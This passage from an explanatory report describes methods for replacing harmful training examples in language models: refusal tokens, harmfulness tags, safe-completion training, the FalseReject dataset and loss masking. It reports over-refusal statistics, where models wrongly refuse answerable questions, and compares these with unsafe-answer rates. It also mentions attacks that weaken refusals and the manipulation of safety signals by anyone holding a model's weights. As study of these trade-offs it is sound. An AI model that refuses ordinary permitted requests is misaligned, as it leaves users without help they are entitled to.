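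| Refusal substitution | Models trained alike, except that one has refusals where the other has deleted examples |

Outsiders can usually vary only the system prompt. For a few open models, such as OLMo, they can also compare the stages of training. Even if they find that over-refusal began during fine-tuning, substituted refusals may not be the cause, because that stage may also include refusals the developer wrote separately.

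A high over-refusal rate is not evidence that a developer used refusal substitution, nor is a low rate evidence against it. The rate could be low because later training on borderline requests paired with answers removed over-refusal that the substituted examples had caused.

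## Replacements that say more than a refusal

A canned refusal doesn't show whether a filter inserted it, which part of the request was harmful, or what a safe answer would have looked like. Corrections, moral education articles and request-specific reasons each supply some of this information, and matched harmless examples limit how broadly the model generalizes the refusal. Developers can also mark the refusal, answer the safe part of the request, add harmless requests that look alarming, or keep the harmful text but exclude it from the training loss.

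### A token that marks the refusal

A forum post, *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, proposed training models to write a special token before each refusal. The system would remove the token before showing the reply to the user, and would never accept it in a user's message. Developers could then measure the probability of a refusal directly. This would help even with a well-trained model, because one that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time still answers it about once in a hundred tries.

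The post also suggested two tokens, one for requests such as racist jokes and another for requests such as bomb instructions. The system would refuse if the first token had a probability above 50% or the second above 1%. By the rule used earlier for single requests, a 1% threshold makes sense if a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal and the token's probabilities are accurate in real use.

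Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, tested the idea. They put a refusal token at the start of every refusal in the fine-tuning data they added, and a response token at the start of every other answer. For a new request x, the system writes the refusal token when

$$p(\text{refusal token} \mid x) > T$$

and the developer can change the threshold T without retraining the model.

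In missing-data theory, a filled-in value harms predictions least when it can't be mistaken for a real one. The refusal token makes a substituted refusal just as recognisable. If only substituted refusals carry the token, a model that fits its data perfectly will give it a probability equal to the swap rate e(x). Each token in a reply becomes part of the input for the rest of it, so forcing the response token should make the model reply as if the developer had deleted the flagged examples, as long as some answers to similar requests remain.

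The response token also combines the probability of all useful answers. In the earlier example, greedy decoding chose "Sorry" with a probability of only 30%, because the other 70% was spread over many opening words. With the two tokens, refusing has a probability of 30% and responding has 70%, so the model answers. The threshold can also correct for too many refusals in the training data. In the example where 10% of training examples but only 0.1% of real requests called for a refusal, the developer would set T at about 99%.

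Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations and about 10,000 refusals. For some versions, they added about 1,000 borderline questions with proper answers. Only one of the five refusal categories concerned safety; others covered problems such as incomplete questions. The table shows results at the default setting, without a chosen threshold.

| Data added to general conversations | Tokens | Unsafe requests refused | Answerable questions refused |
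|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 55.2% | 1.3% |
| Refusals | No | 99.2% | 31.8% |
| Refusals | Yes | 99.5% | 32.9% |
| Refusals and borderline questions | No | 99.2% | 18.2% |
| Refusals and borderline questions | Yes | 99.5% | 13.3% |

The tokens reduced wrong refusals only when the data included borderline questions, and those questions helped more than the tokens did. Lowering T to 0.1 in the last version raised refusals of unsafe requests to 100%, but it also raised wrong refusals to 22.8%.

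Giving each category its own token worked better. When Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold for two categories, the refusal rate for questions classed as indeterminate, one of the two, rose from 85.6% to 93.6%, while wrong refusals hardly changed, from 11.6% to 11.9%. A developer could use the same method to be strict about pathogens and lenient about swearing.

The control is incomplete. Of 323 replies that began with the response token, 46 (14%) were still refusals. In a separate experiment on questions about dates, the rate of wrong refusals stayed above about 35% at every threshold, apparently because the model had also learned to refuse from its general conversations. To make the threshold work, a developer would have to find and mark the refusals in those conversations too.

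The token also doesn't distinguish correct refusals from those the filter attached to harmless questions, since both carry it. Developers could give substituted refusals their own token and suppress only that token if those refusals proved unreliable. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

### Tags inside harmful text

Maini and colleagues used a similar marker in pretraining, but put it in the harmful text instead of before a refusal. They inserted a harmfulness tag at random positions in each unsafe passage, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. The model learned to predict the tag where the text was harmful. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

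When the finished model writes a reply, a procedure called Safe Beam Search keeps several possible continuations at once. At each step it discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next and keeps the most fluent of the rest. Unlike Jain and colleagues' threshold, this cut-off is relative, so it removes half of the candidates even when all of them are harmless.

After the mathematics training that weakened the other models' refusals, attacks on the model pretrained with tags succeeded about 8% of the time. They succeeded about 30% of the time on a model that had ordinary pretraining and was trained with the tag only in fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn the tag during pretraining for its effect to last.

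The tag and the search may not explain the whole difference, though. The model with the 8% rate seems to have had the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education articles as well as the tag, while the other had none of these in pretraining. The same additions without the tag gave a rate of 20.0%, so the tag and the search together probably lowered the rate by about 12 points, still more than any single addition to the data did.

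As with other warning tags, the model still learns to write the harmful text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that anyone with the model's weights can manipulate the signal meant to steer it away from that text. The refusal token has the same weakness. The search also takes extra computation, because the model has to look one token ahead for every candidate.

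### Answering the safe part

A marked refusal is easier to control, but someone with a partly reasonable request still gets no help. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to answer as much of a request as they safely can.

OpenAI's o3 model gave full calculations in reply to a technically worded question about igniting a firework composition from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same information. Refusal training failed here because it had taught the model to judge the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise, rather than the danger of its own answer.

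OpenAI's replacement, called safe-completion training, starts with fine-tuning on three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests directly, gives only general information when the details would be dangerous, and otherwise declines with a brief reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then gives each reply two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is their product:

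$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, such as by explaining a refusal well or suggesting something safer. The table uses invented scores to show how this might work for a question about how burglars get past a common front-door lock.

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A canned refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
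| A refusal with a reason and advice on better locks | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| A general account of common methods and how to guard against them | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same account with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A reward for choosing correctly between answering and refusing would give the canned refusal full marks if the question counted as harmful. The new reward gives it very little because it doesn't help anyone. The last row shows a possible problem. Making an answer slightly less safe can raise its reward if the change makes it helpful enough, so the outcome depends on how much minor leaks lower the safety score.

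Yuan and colleagues compared two models, meant to differ only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained on safe completions was safer than the other on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by an average of more than one point on a four-point scale.

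That last gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could gain a whole point just by adding a warning to each refusal. The scale gives a plain refusal 1 point and a reply with some safety education 2. Ratings by outside reviewers are better evidence because they didn't see OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, the reviewers judged 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

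The new model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. OpenAI found a similar difference between GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, and o3. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not be the only cause.

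None of this tests safe completions as replacements for existing training examples. Most of the change came during reinforcement learning, where the model writes new replies and receives scores for them. A developer with a flagged dataset could still use the three kinds of reply when writing replacements, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work without reinforcement learning.

OpenAI has kept the approach's central idea of judging the output. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of replies and actions that its policies allow. A canned refusal would count as safe, so OpenAI measures refusals of legitimate requests separately. Astra did better than GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models on the two measures together, and OpenAI found it less likely to add excessive or judgemental warnings.

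*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach that keeps the refusal and steers the rest of the reply toward an explanation and safer alternatives. This would help users who are correctly refused, but those refused by mistake still wouldn't get what they asked for. Kim and Kim's experiments suggest that training on a stock refusal followed by reasons doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes.

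### Showing where the boundary lies

A developer can also leave the flagged examples unchanged and add harmless requests that look like them. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of about 16,000 such requests across 44 sensitive subjects, with written answers for the 15,000 meant for training.

To make the requests, one language model listed the people, places, objects and ideas in existing harmful prompts. A second model used these lists to write a harmless request that sounded dangerous, and a third judged whether it was really unsafe. Zhang and colleagues then gave each request to a group of models and kept it only if at least one refused. A final check confirmed that it was harmless. If a request failed, the second model tried again using the feedback.

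Each answer first distinguishes a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one. It then answers the safe reading in detail, explains what would be risky about the unsafe one, and ends with a short caution. Like a request-specific rationale, these answers explain why something is harmful, but they also show what would make a similar request acceptable.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 from FalseReject. The general examples came from either Tulu-3, a collection of ordinary instructions, or OpenThoughts, whose answers include long written reasoning. The table shows the share of acceptable replies to OR-Bench's hard prompts, which are meant to be harmless, and to SORRY-Bench's harmful prompts.

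| Model | General data | OR-Bench, without → with FalseReject | SORRY-Bench, without → with FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tulu-3 | 53% → 77% | 92% → 95% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tulu-3 | 45% → 65% | 95% → 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OpenThoughts | 98% → 100% | 44% → 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenThoughts | 98% → 100% | 33% → 98% |

The models trained on Tulu-3 had been refusing too much, and FalseReject reduced this without making them less safe. The reasoning models had been answering almost everything, including most of the harmful requests, and about 1,300 harmless examples were enough to stop that. The warnings about unsafe readings probably explain this, since the dataset isn't supposed to contain any harmful requests.

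These scores may overstate how well the models distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, full answers and "safe partial compliance" (recognising a danger while still helping). They counted partial compliance as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that gave every sensitive request the same cautious, two-sided answer would therefore score 100% on both without distinguishing between them. FalseReject's answers all follow that pattern, so some of the models may have learned to do this.

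The share of full answers would show how often users with harmless questions got what they asked for. Zhang and colleagues report it for 29 existing models but not in their main results for the models they trained. Their table also lists identical OR-Bench results for two small models (56.48% before and 69.60% after), which looks like a copying error. The larger models in the table above aren't affected.

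### Leaving the answer out of the loss

With loss masking, the harmful text stays in the training data but the model gets no reward for predicting it. Let lᵢ be 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other. The loss then covers only the unflagged tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{i:\,l_i=0} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The model can still use the flagged tokens to predict what follows. Suppose a web page explains how to force a window and then quotes a police officer on how to prevent it. Masking the instructions keeps the model from learning to write them, but representing them well still helps it predict the officer's advice.

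In ordinary fine-tuning, masking usually has the same effect as deletion, because masking the only answer in a conversation leaves nothing to train on. Masking can help only when harmless text follows the harmful text, as on many web pages or in a conversation where the assistant later corrects itself.

Wang and colleagues tested masking on OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had filtered toxic text from its data. They repeated the last part of its pretraining with toxic Reddit posts making up about 5% of the text. One version masked the toxic sentences. Another used an unlikelihood loss, which adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each flagged token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is one half and close to zero when p is small.

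Wang and colleagues measured recognition of toxicity by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Both versions recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same posts, and wrote much less toxic text. Adding only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so in this experiment the model needed to see toxic text to get better at identifying it. But when the researchers added more toxic posts, the masked model's writing became somewhat more toxic, though far less so than with normal training.

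The unlikelihood loss made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts. It is also more sensitive than masking to a filter's mistakes, because it pushes the model away from every flagged word, whereas masking text by mistake only wastes that text.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the model on facts about invented authors and masked the authors' names. The model then used a name in only 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after normal training. But it still learned most of the facts that normal training taught. It answered 20.8% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 3.5% before training and 28.2% after normal training.

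That is a good result for insults, because the words themselves do the harm. But the danger in a page about making a pathogen is the facts, and any that the mask misses will stay in the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the largest models with masked medical words needed about three times as much fine-tuning text to regain normal medical ability as a model treated with an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after training. Replacing the medical words with a marker raised this to about 13 times.

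Masking also can't teach a model how to reply to a harmful request. It may help the model recognise one, but the developer still has to supply refusals or safe answers from somewhere else.

### Leaks, borrowed habits and checking

A more informative replacement can go wrong in more ways than a refusal can. For example, a partial answer may include a detail that helps someone do harm. In their controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues found slightly more unsafe replies to malicious prompts about illegal activity after safe-completion training, though they think the additional failures were probably minor.

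Language models write most replacements, so their mistakes become training data. Maini and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, to rewrite far more web pages than people could read. Zhang and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet for FalseReject's ordinary answers and used DeepSeek-R1 for those with written reasoning. They had people check the test requests but describe no similar check of the training answers.

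A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its habits as well as its errors, as when Conmy's Llama model picked up Qwen's denials of censored facts. A developer who has one model write thousands of answers about politics or medicine could pass on that model's biases in the same way. Using several models to write the answers might weaken the influence of any one model's habits, but it would also make the answers less consistent.

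A canned refusal avoids both problems and is easy to check, because a text search can confirm that 10,000 refusals all have the approved wording. By contrast, if 1% of 10,000 tailored answers contained a harmful detail and reviewers caught 90% of those, ten harmful answers would remain. The text search checks only that the answer is safe, not whether the request deserved a refusal.

Even experienced developers find it hard to grade full answers. OpenAI traced a poor score in its safety tests of GPT-5.5 to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so the tests were wrong to mark them down. A grader that made the same mistake during training would penalise good translations.

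### When a short refusal is better

A short refusal is better when the user has clearly said they intend to hurt someone. Under the policy Yuan and colleagues describe, a model should courteously refuse a user who wants to blow up a building, even if the information requested is general enough to give to anyone else.

A refusal is also better when a leak would be disastrous. Suppose one in 1,000 tailored answers reveals a dangerous detail, and such a leak is 10,000 times as bad as an unhelpful refusal. The expected harm from each tailored answer is then ten times the harm from a refusal. If a leak is only 100 times as bad, the expected harm is a tenth of the harm from a refusal, and the tailored answer is worth the risk. Most flagged text is probably closer to the second case.

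OpenAI still relies on refusals for some subjects, combining trained refusals with separate classifiers. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get disallowed help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers design such requests to look legitimate, so a model that tried to be partly helpful would give them more usable information than one that refused.

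Small developers may use short refusals because they can't afford to write and check thousands of tailored answers. A short refusal is reasonable if someone has confirmed that the request is harmful. If nobody has, deleting the example is safer than teaching the model to refuse what may be a harmless question.

A refusal can be short without being generic. Kim and Kim, for example, tested one-sentence reasons. A sentence such as "Entering your neighbour's house without permission is burglary" takes no longer to read than an apology.
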